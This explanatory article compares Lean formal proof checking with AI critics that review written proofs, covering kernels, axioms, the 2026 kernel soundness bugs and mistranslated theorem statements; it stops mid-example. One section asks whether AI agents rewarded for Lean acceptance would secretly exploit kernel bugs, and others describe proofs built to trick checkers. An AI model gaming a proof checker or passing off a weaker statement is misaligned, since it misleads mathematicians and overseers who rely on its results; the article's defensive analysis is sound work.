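# Formal proof checking and natural-language critique as ways to verify mathematical reasoning

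## What are the two ways of checking a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from definitions and known facts. For most of history, the only way to check one was to have another mathematician read it. Computers now offer two more ways. In formal proof checking, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a language so precise that a program can check every inference. Mathematicians most often use Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that combines a language for statements and proofs with a program that checks them. In natural-language critique, a language model, called a critic, reads the proof in words and ordinary notation and reports whether it holds and where it fails.

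Both methods matter more than they did a few years ago because AI systems now write more mathematics than people can referee. According to *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), an essay hostile to the release, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on October 6, 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) notes that a system can produce in minutes a 20-page proof attempt that an expert may need days to verify. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a website collecting Paul Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has offered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so.

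Referees can also decline to check a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) begins with a paper that came back without a full review. The reviewer had not looked for an error, because claimed proofs of that problem almost always contain a subtle one and few number theorists would agree to search for it. The author spent the following months formalizing the argument in Lean, with AI coding agents writing most of the code. Other mathematicians use natural-language critique. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), many colleagues have told Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich that they now run drafts past an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

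### One theorem, written twice

A simple theorem, that the sum of two odd integers is even, shows how each method works. A textbook might prove it like this.

> Let a and b be odd integers. Then there are integers k and m with a = 2k + 1 and b = 2m + 1. Adding them gives a + b = 2k + 2m + 2 = 2(k + m + 1). Since k + m + 1 is an integer, a + b is even.

This is a natural-language proof. It relies on the reader to know what "odd" means and to see why the algebra works. In *Thinking Machines*, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) point out that such proofs follow no fixed list of logical rules, so checking one requires understanding each step. In a formal proof, every symbol has an explicit definition and every step applies an explicit rule, so a machine can check whether the rule fits.

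In Lean, the theorem looks like this before anyone has proved it:

```lean
theorem sum_of_two_odds (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

`theorem` introduces a name. The first bracket declares that a and b are integers (ℤ). The next two contain the hypotheses that a is odd and that b is odd, labeled `ha` and `hb` so that the proof can refer to them. The conclusion, `Even (a + b)`, follows the last colon. The proof belongs after `:= by`, where `sorry` is a placeholder.

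`Odd` and `Even` come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers write and review, rather than from Lean itself. In Mathlib, a number a is odd if a = 2k + 1 for some k, and x is even if x = r + r for some r (LeanSearch, *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity*). The theorem's meaning therefore depends on definitions stored in Mathlib. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

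Lean compiles the three lines above with only a warning about the `sorry`. Compiling at this stage means that Lean can parse the text, every name in it is defined, and the pieces fit together, for instance that `Odd` applies to an integer. It doesn't show whether the theorem is true. The tutorial Learn X in Y Minutes includes a theorem that states only `False`, with `sorry` as its proof, and that compiles too.

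To prove the theorem, one replaces the placeholder:

```lean
theorem sum_of_two_odds (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha    -- a = 2 * k + 1
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb    -- b = 2 * m + 1
  use k + m + 1           -- the number r with a + b = r + r
  rw [hk, hm]             -- replace a and b by these expressions
  ring                    -- finish by algebra
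```

Each line is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. (Lean ignores the comments after the double dashes.) The first two tactics unpack the hypotheses and name the integers k and m. The third supplies k + m + 1 as the number whose double is a + b. That leaves an equation, which the last two tactics rewrite and prove. The formal proof follows the written one quite closely here, but it did not have to. Mathlib already contains this theorem under the name `Odd.add_odd`, so the single line `exact ha.add_odd hb` would also have worked.

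### What the kernel checks

Tactics are programs, some of them long, and they can have bugs. Lean therefore separates constructing a proof from checking it. The tactics produce a proof term, which is a single, often enormous expression in a much simpler language. Lean passes that term to its kernel, the small part of the system that decides whether to accept a proof.

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and checks that it agrees with the statement after unfolding definitions and carrying out computations in both. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, nobody therefore has to trust the tactics, or the person or AI system that chose them. If a tactic is faulty, the kernel rejects the term it produces. The kernel itself may have defects, but it is only a couple of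 thousand lines long, according to the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. It is also simple enough that other people have written independent checkers, which recheck exported proofs.

Every formal proof rests in the end on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard in Lean:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two objects, they become equal in the quotient, the new collection that mathematicians form by merging linked objects.
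- `Classical.choice`: from any type that has at least one element, one can pick an element.

Users can add their own axioms, which is risky. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's official manual shows how someone who postulates `False` can then prove that 2 = 5. The placeholder `sorry` also uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything.

This matters in practice because a theorem can depend on a `sorry` several files away. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof cites an unfinished lemma. The Lean language reference recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, neither the proof nor anything it relies on has a gap. The same manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has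 a proof but cannot check whether the statement is the intended one. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* concludes that human review has moved to the statement and the definitions behind it.

### What a critic is given and what it returns

A critic works on the text. Suppose the author of the written proof had been careless about the letters:

1. Let a and b be odd integers.
2. Then there is an integer k with a = 2k + 1 and b = 2k + 1.
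3. So a + b = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1).
4. Hence a + b is even.

Step 2 is wrong because it uses the same integer k for both a and b. The integers can differ, so the step relies on the unstated assumption that a = b. Step 3 then implies that the sum of two odd numbers is always twice an odd number, but 1 + 3 = 4 is a counterexample. The mistake is easy to make. *Proving Sum of Odds is Even*, an online lesson from Axiom Academy, lists distinct variables among the things that make the proof rigorous. The conclusion in step 4 is still true, which makes the error easier to miss.

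*LeanPRM* (2026) describes a typical critic, a model that receives the theorem and the numbered steps of a proof. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step correct or incorrect, and gives a verdict on the whole proof. In the example above, a good critic would label step 1 correct, mark step 2 as the first error, explain that a and b need separate integers, and reject the proof.

Other designs give the model more information or run it more than once. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which tests AI systems on research problems in theoretical computer science, also gives the critic the problem's context and a correct reference proof. The critic checks each candidate proof four times, and the proof passes only if the critic accepts it at least three times.

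A critic's explanation needs checking as well as its verdict. A critic that rejected the flawed proof because "4k + 2 need not be even" would reach the right verdict for a false reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) therefore compares a critic's reasons and the error location it gives with expert annotations, and critics score lower than when only their verdicts are checked.

A critic's objection to a proof does not necessarily mean the theorem is false. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

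### Translating statements and translating proofs

Somebody has to write the Lean text before the kernel can check anything. When an AI system writes it from ordinary mathematics, this is called autoformalization, a term that covers two quite different jobs.

The first step in formal checking is to translate the statement into a formal language such as Lean. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) reproduces a prompt that asks a model for the Lean version of a sentence, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The translation must be faithful to the original's meaning, which is difficult to ensure. The kernel can't check this, so an unfaithful statement can compile and even have a valid proof.

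The second job is to supply the proof. For some researchers this means translating the written argument, and for others it means searching for any proof of the formal statement that the kernel will accept. Either way, proofs are hard to find, but checking them takes little compute, so a model can try repeatedly and let the kernel reject the failures. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, calls the statement the harder part to evaluate, because Lean can check the proof once the statement is right.

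*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of checking in sequence, and illustrates it with the sum of two even numbers, an example similar to the one above. One model turns the sentence into a Lean statement that ends in `sorry`. Lean checks that the statement compiles, and if it does not, the model tries again, up to ten times by default. A second language model then checks whether the Lean statement matches the sentence, which Lean's kernel cannot do, and can reject the statement. Once the statement passes both checks, a third model looks for a proof, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts.

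### Where the methods came from

Proof assistants go back to Automath, which the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began in the late 1960s. In the 1970s, Robin Milner's LCF introduced the design in which only a small trusted core can create a theorem, however elaborate the programs around it. Other well-known systems are Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq), HOL Light and Mizar. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib as a separate library in 2017.

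For decades people translated proofs into formal language by hand. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. Early attempts to automate this used translation models trained on pairs of formal and ordinary text. Large language models could later translate competition problems after seeing a few examples, and researchers soon used them to check written solutions by formalizing the reasoning, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) recounts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which its AI had generated in 11 days.

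Model critics are much newer than formal proof checkers. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to estimate whether a solution to a grade-school word problem was correct, and in 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained one to judge each step of a solution. Both models returned scores, and critics that wrote explanations came later.

### How to compare them

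Four terms describe how well a checking method works. A method is sound if everything it accepts is correct. Its coverage is the share of arguments on which it can give a verdict. Its false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect proofs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects or fails to confirm.

None of these is enough on its own. A program that rejected every proof would be sound but useless. *AdvancedMathBench* reports two models that approved more than 95% of correct proofs but gave a valid objection to fewer than a third of the wrong ones. Formal methods can also reject correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026), which uses Lean to check written proofs, failed to confirm 15 of 56 fully correct ones.

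The share of accepted proofs that are wrong also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are right. Suppose that 20 of 100 submitted proofs are right, and that a critic accepts 10% of the wrong proofs and rejects 10% of the right ones. It will accept 18 right proofs and 8 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

Formal checking gives strong assurance that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it covers fewer arguments because someone must first translate each one and formalize any definitions that Mathlib lacks. When a translation fails, it is hard to tell whether the proof is wrong or the translator wasn't good enough. A natural-language critic can read any argument, but its verdict isn't guaranteed to be correct.

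The two methods also check different things, since the kernel checks a Lean proof while a critic reads the written one. In the flawed proof above, an AI system that translated step 2 literally would get stuck, because the final equation does not follow when a and b are expressed using different integers. A less literal system might add the missing letter m without comment and produce the correct Lean proof shown earlier. The kernel would accept that proof, which establishes the theorem, but the mistake would remain in the written text. A critic could find the mistake in step 2, although it might also miss it.

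## How far can an accepted formal proof be trusted?

When Lean accepts a proof, people usually conclude that the formal statement is true. That conclusion relies on several other things being right, which together make up the trusted base:

- Lean's logic is consistent, so nobody can derive a contradiction from its rules. (A contradiction would make every statement provable, including the false ones.)
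- The kernel applies those rules correctly.
- The compiler turned the kernel's source code into a correct program, and the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers, works too.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones.
- The kernel checked the theorem that the reader has in view, and not some other one.

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these conditions into advice for readers. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, sets out four questions to ask about any body of Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

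1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Somebody has to read the Lean statement and its definitions to find out.
2. Does the code compile? The reader has to build it again, or find someone with a big enough computer.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? The command `#print axioms` exposes gaps and extra assumptions, and a tool called comparator checks that the proved statement is the right one.
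4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Independent checkers address this, and a command called `lake check` now runs several of them.

Buzzard was writing about OpenAI's October release, in which about 290 of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. For many of them, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on where a proof came from. Lean's official guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be built to trick the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The check marks in the editor are enough for an honest proof by a colleague, but the guide recommends using the comparator tool every time a proof might be malicious.

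### Compiling the code again

The reader compiles a project by running Lake, Lean's build tool. A build that ends without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the blue double check marks. Rute (2025) remarked on the Lean community's chat forum that proofs by cranks and AI systems often don't even compile.

For the largest proofs, even compiling the code is hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete files as it compiles. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that nothing could be claimed about the proof until the code compiled. The company then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

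A correct proof can fail to compile because Lean itself keeps changing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write a website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Two of the files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, the current release, because newer versions had changed how certain tactics behave. The agents repaired both without altering any statement. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for rechecking the proofs specified which Lean version to use.

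### Checking what the code proves

Code that compiles may still rest on an unfinished lemma or an added axiom, and `#print axioms` will list either one. An author might add an axiom without meaning to deceive, for instance to assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize. But Rute thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Lean's kernel normally carries out computations itself by applying the rules of the logic, which can be very slow. With native evaluation, Lean instead compiles the computation, runs it as an ordinary program and adopts the result as an axiom. Trusting the proof then requires trusting the whole compiler, along with every library function whose compiled version differs from its logical definition.

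Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an invalid proof that Lean marked with blue check marks. While using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review, the security company found a text-handling function that gave one result in Lean's logic and another in compiled code. Accepting both results produces a contradiction, from which the company derived the tiny "proof". The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom for the native computation, which revealed the proof's reliance on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

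According to Lean's guide, specific tactics that use native evaluation internally are generally trustworthy. But independent checkers cannot recheck proofs that use these tactics because they have no access to the compiler, so anyone who wants the strongest assurance has to avoid native evaluation.

The list of axioms a proof depends on can also change while the proof stays the same. In the Artificial Wasteland files, eight theorems began to depend on `Classical.choice` when Lean was updated to version 4.36.0, because Lean found a different library proof for one routine step. The theorems' meaning did not change, and the axiom is one of the standard three. The new dependency mattered only because the website had advertised proofs without that axiom.

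However, the listing is not enough to guard against a malicious proof. Lean code can do almost anything while it builds, including changing how Lean interprets the theorem statement or inserting a theorem that the kernel never checked. The tool lean4checker catches some of this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel, but it does not check that the stored files are well formed.

Comparator goes further by checking the proof against a theorem statement that the reader writes. The statement goes in a "challenge" file, which in the odd-numbers example would contain the three lines ending in `sorry`, and the proposed proof goes in a separate "solution" file. A short configuration file names the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit, as shown on the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof term. It then replays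 the proof outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can no longer interfere, using Lean's kernel, an external checker or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the challenge.

Rute asked for a tool like this in May 2025 and wanted people to treat any failure of it as seriously as a kernel bug. Lean's guide calls comparator with external checkers the gold standard, but lists the assumptions that remain: the logic is sound, the sandbox and comparator's own code work, the challenge file states the right theorem, and no single bug affects all the checkers. In July 2026, a false proof got past two checkers that each had a different bug.

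### The kernel defects of July and August 2026

Lean's kernel had a good record until 2026. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about one of the independent checkers, nobody reported a soundness bug (one that lets a false statement through) in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few in the years that followed. In 2026, AI models became good at finding these bugs.

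The first fix of the summer, on July 22, was for a bug that could make the kernel accept any theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits the discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such code could already get false proofs accepted in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

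Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has found an exception. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, accepted it.

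The proof was false, and de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces its acceptance to a missing check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if it occurs inside another type in its own definition, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements.

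Nanoda did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey's project had fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof passed a version of nanoda from before that fix, because that version wrongly accepted the part of the proof that the official kernel failed to inspect. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had recently become strong enough to find them.

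*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, acknowledges that using comparator did not by itself protect people from the bug. It advises anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. Five correct soundness bugs, a sixth corrects a possible one, and the rest fix lesser faults or add precautions. Only two of the soundness bugs, the Collatz one and one of Selsam's, could have let a false proof pass comparator when it ran only the official kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda caught every bug that Selsam's search found.

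### The dispute over independent checkers

The Collatz episode seemed to undermine a main argument for Lean's design, that a stored proof is a certificate anyone can check independently. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, cites an earlier blog post by de Moura, "Who Watches the Provers?" (March 2026), for this idea. Two days after the fix, Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs also takes a great deal of memory, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first breaks down, that the spare doesn't run either.

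Paulson's second objection is that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and the related HOL systems, the kernel contains only a few basic principles. The developers built inductive types and recursive functions from those principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a contradiction. This work is laborious but only has to be done once. These systems also follow the LCF design, in which only the kernel can create a theorem, so they don't need to store proofs. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to readers who care about soundness above all.

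De Moura draws the opposite conclusion about independent checkers. A false proof had to exploit different bugs in two programs, and the bug in nanoda had already been fixed, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. De Moura also defends storing proofs as more secure, because the kernel can check them in its own process, away from the code that produced them.

Evidence that appeared after Paulson wrote favors de Moura on whether independent checkers catch anything. Nanoda rejected false proofs that the official kernel would have accepted, including one that would have passed comparator without Nanoda. But Selsam was looking for bugs, and nobody had noticed the two checkers disagreeing about a real theorem, so Paulson's remark may still describe ordinary practice. The episode also shows that the independence of checkers matters more than their number. Lean4lean, a third checker,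 had the Collatz bug too, because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

Paulson has the stronger argument about complexity. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code he would keep out of a kernel, and Lean's developers have since begun a "kernel renovation" to simplify theirs. Breitner thinks the worries about the theory of nested inductive types are overblown but agrees that the bookkeeping in the program is intricate. In August he released a tool that builds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, an approach similar to the one Paulson recommends.

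### Is the logic itself consistent?

Even a perfect kernel's acceptance of a proof would establish nothing if the logic behind the kernel contained a contradiction. Bertrand Russell found such a contradiction in mathematics in 1901, by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales describes two remedies. Ernst Zermelo restricted which sets exist, which led to ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics today. Russell's type theory, from which Lean's logic descends, made the definition of the contradictory set ungrammatical.

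Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. This means that if either system is free of contradictions, so is the other. No one can prove outright that either is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem such a proof would need assumptions at least as doubtful as the system itself. But logicians have studied the set-theoretic system for decades without finding a contradiction.

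Two equiconsistent systems can prove different theorems. For example, if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with the added false claim that ZFC is inconsistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show a stronger relationship for statements in second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, which can express a good deal of ordinary mathematics. Such a statement has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who accepts that set theory therefore has no further reason to distrust Lean's logic for these statements.

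### Kernels with correctness proofs

Extra checkers make it less likely that a bug goes unnoticed. A more direct remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts an invalid proof. Carneiro has worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, but in the summer of 2026 it was unfinished and did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura notes that completing the part on inductive types would have exposed the Collatz bug.

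Breitner wanted something sooner. On July 30 he and Claude began a first attempt, a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The work led to con-leche, a new kernel whose correctness proof covers every run in advance. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

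By the theorem about con-leche, every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each object of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. Even with this guarantee, con-leche needs about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

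This guarantee assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent and that con-leche's own correctness proof is valid. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the argument is circular, though not fatally. For con-leche to be unsound for this reason, its correctness proof would have to contain an error that also happened to trigger an undiscovered bug in the official kernel, and that summer's bugs could be reached only through unusual code that bypasses Lean's normal front end.

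A larger risk is that the proof describes con-leche's source code, while the computer runs the output of Lean's compiler, supported by Lean's runtime. Trail of Bits found its mismatch in this layer, and others have found faults there too. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that Claude tested a compression library written in Lean overnight with more than 105 million inputs. One result was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, an error in which a program reaches past the end of the memory set aside for it.

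To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs run on different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both would have the same bug.

Since version 4.35.0, released in October 2026, Lean has come with all of these kernels. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. Adding `--paranoid` also runs the four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

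| Kernel | Written in | Origin | Correctness proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | Lean's developers | None |
| nanoda | Rust | Independent | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | New | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | Follows con-leche's algorithm |

When Artificial Wasteland ran the paranoid check on its 26 files, every kernel accepted them. The article warns, however, that the axioms `lake check` reports are those of everything in the export, including Lean's own basic library, so they are the same even for a project whose only theorem uses no axioms. One still needs `#print axioms` to see which axioms a particular theorem depends on. `lake check` also does not replace comparator, because it rechecks the statements in the project and has no trusted challenge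 file to compare them with.

Developers who want additional checkers can find them at the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site that had 36 by December 2026 and now includes tests based on the Collatz bug. Mathematicians soon ran Con-leche on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The main obstacle to external checking is now the size of proofs. De Moura writes that the present method does not scale to the largest projects. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million, and some members of the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion. The proofs that are hardest for people to read are therefore also the hardest to recheck. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

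### Have AI systems exploited a kernel bug on their own?

An AI agent that is rewarded when Lean accepts a proof can earn the reward by proving the theorem or by finding a bug that makes Lean accept a false proof. In July and August, models helped people find such bugs, and some observers worried that an agent might exploit one without telling anyone.

There is no confirmed case of an AI agent trying to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. Breitner wrote on December 3, 2026, that he had never seen one do so, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. He had closely followed the Collatz "disproof" of four months earlier, so he evidently doesn't count it as an exception. A year before Breitner wrote this, Rute had also described AI proofs that exploit quirks of Lean as rare. Rute's examples ranged from true soundness bugs to inconsistent assumptions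 placed before the theorem, which don't require a bug.

These are the impressions of two well-placed people, and no one has published a systematic search. An exploit that fooled every checker would also go unnoticed, at least at first. Still, a formal proof can be rechecked at any time, so a later fix or a new checker could catch a false proof that passes today. Rechecking with several kernels also takes little effort for a project of ordinary size, so it is a sensible precaution even if no agent has yet tried to cheat in this way.

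## How does translation into Lean change what a theorem says?

An AI system can also mislead people with a valid proof if the Lean statement it proves differs from the theorem they had in mind. Comparator cannot prevent this, because the statement in its challenge file may be the wrong one. In Rute's discussion thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow judged it very hard for an average referee to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even when the author is honest and cooperative.

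The effect of a mismatch depends on how the two statements are logically related. If the Lean statement is stronger than the original, a proof of it also proves the original, but the stronger statement may be false and therefore impossible to prove, so these errors tend to cause false rejections. If the Lean statement is weaker, it may be easy to prove, but the proof does not establish the original theorem, and accepting it as if it did is a false acceptance.

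### Hypotheses and quantifiers

The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use it to show how a translation can go wrong. In standard Lean notation, their faithful version is:

```lean
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
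    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The last line of the statement means that K contains a point x where f(x) is at least f(y) for every y in K.

Without the hypothesis `(hne : K.Nonempty)`, the theorem statement still compiles but is false. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no point x where a function could reach a maximum. No system could prove this version, and someone who saw the attempts fail might suspect an error in the textbook proof.

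Dropping a hypothesis does no harm if the theorem holds without it. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five Lean benchmarks, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) criticize the Lean version of a textbook exercise about linear maps for omitting the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the result needs. But the Lean version is true, and more general than the original, because the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, gives every subspace a complement in any dimension, and that is enough to prove the exercise.

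Translators can also add a hypothesis without noticing. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, describe a textbook statement about series that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translated with this hypothesis:

```lean
(hb : HasSum b t)
```

In Mathlib this means that the terms of b add up to t in any order. For real numbers, that requires the series to converge absolutely, meaning the sum stays finite when every term is made positive. The Lean theorem therefore excludes series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converge only because positive and negative terms offset each other. The textbook version has no such restriction, but two AI judges and two of three human reviewers accepted the translation.

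The order of quantifiers matters too. Mohammad and Sheikh's third version of the extreme value theorem has the right hypotheses but a different conclusion:

```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The faithful version requires a single x that works for every y. In the mistranslated version, x may depend on y, so one can choose x = y, and the claim becomes f(y) ≤ f(y). The proof takes one line and uses neither compactness nor continuity, but Lean would accept it as a proof of a theorem named `evt`.

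### Zero, division and subtraction

Buzzard gives an example on the Xena Project blog that amounts to this:

```lean
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n := by
  sorry
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles, but Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. A faithful version would require x, y and z to be positive.

In other statements the same oversight has the opposite effect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this one in the FormalMath benchmark:

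```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  sorry
```

The original problem assumes that for every positive n, the values of a at the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ, and asks for a proof that n divides a(n). The Lean version also assumes this for n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies this hypothesis, so any conclusion follows from it, and proving the Lean theorem does not prove the original claim.

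Lean's arithmetic also differs from ordinary usage because a Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib defines x / 0 as 0 and the square root of a negative real number as 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Another FormalMath problem runs into this:

```lean
theorem inclusion :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4*b + 5} := by
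  sorry
```

In ordinary arithmetic, the first set is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and the second is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so the first lies inside the second. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so the second set becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. The theorem is then false, because 2 is in the first set but not the second. The same subtraction rule can also make a false claim provable, such as n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n.

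These conventions are easy to overlook. One exercise in *Beyond Compilation* asks for a proof that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. An AI agent translated it almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis of the translation without containing the identity. One human reviewer gave the translation 10 out of 10, and the other two gave it 5 and 2.

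### Empty conditions and missing parts

A condition can also lose its content because of how the translator phrased it. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench had a problem about an infinite repeating word with shortest period N. It expressed "shortest" like this:

```lean
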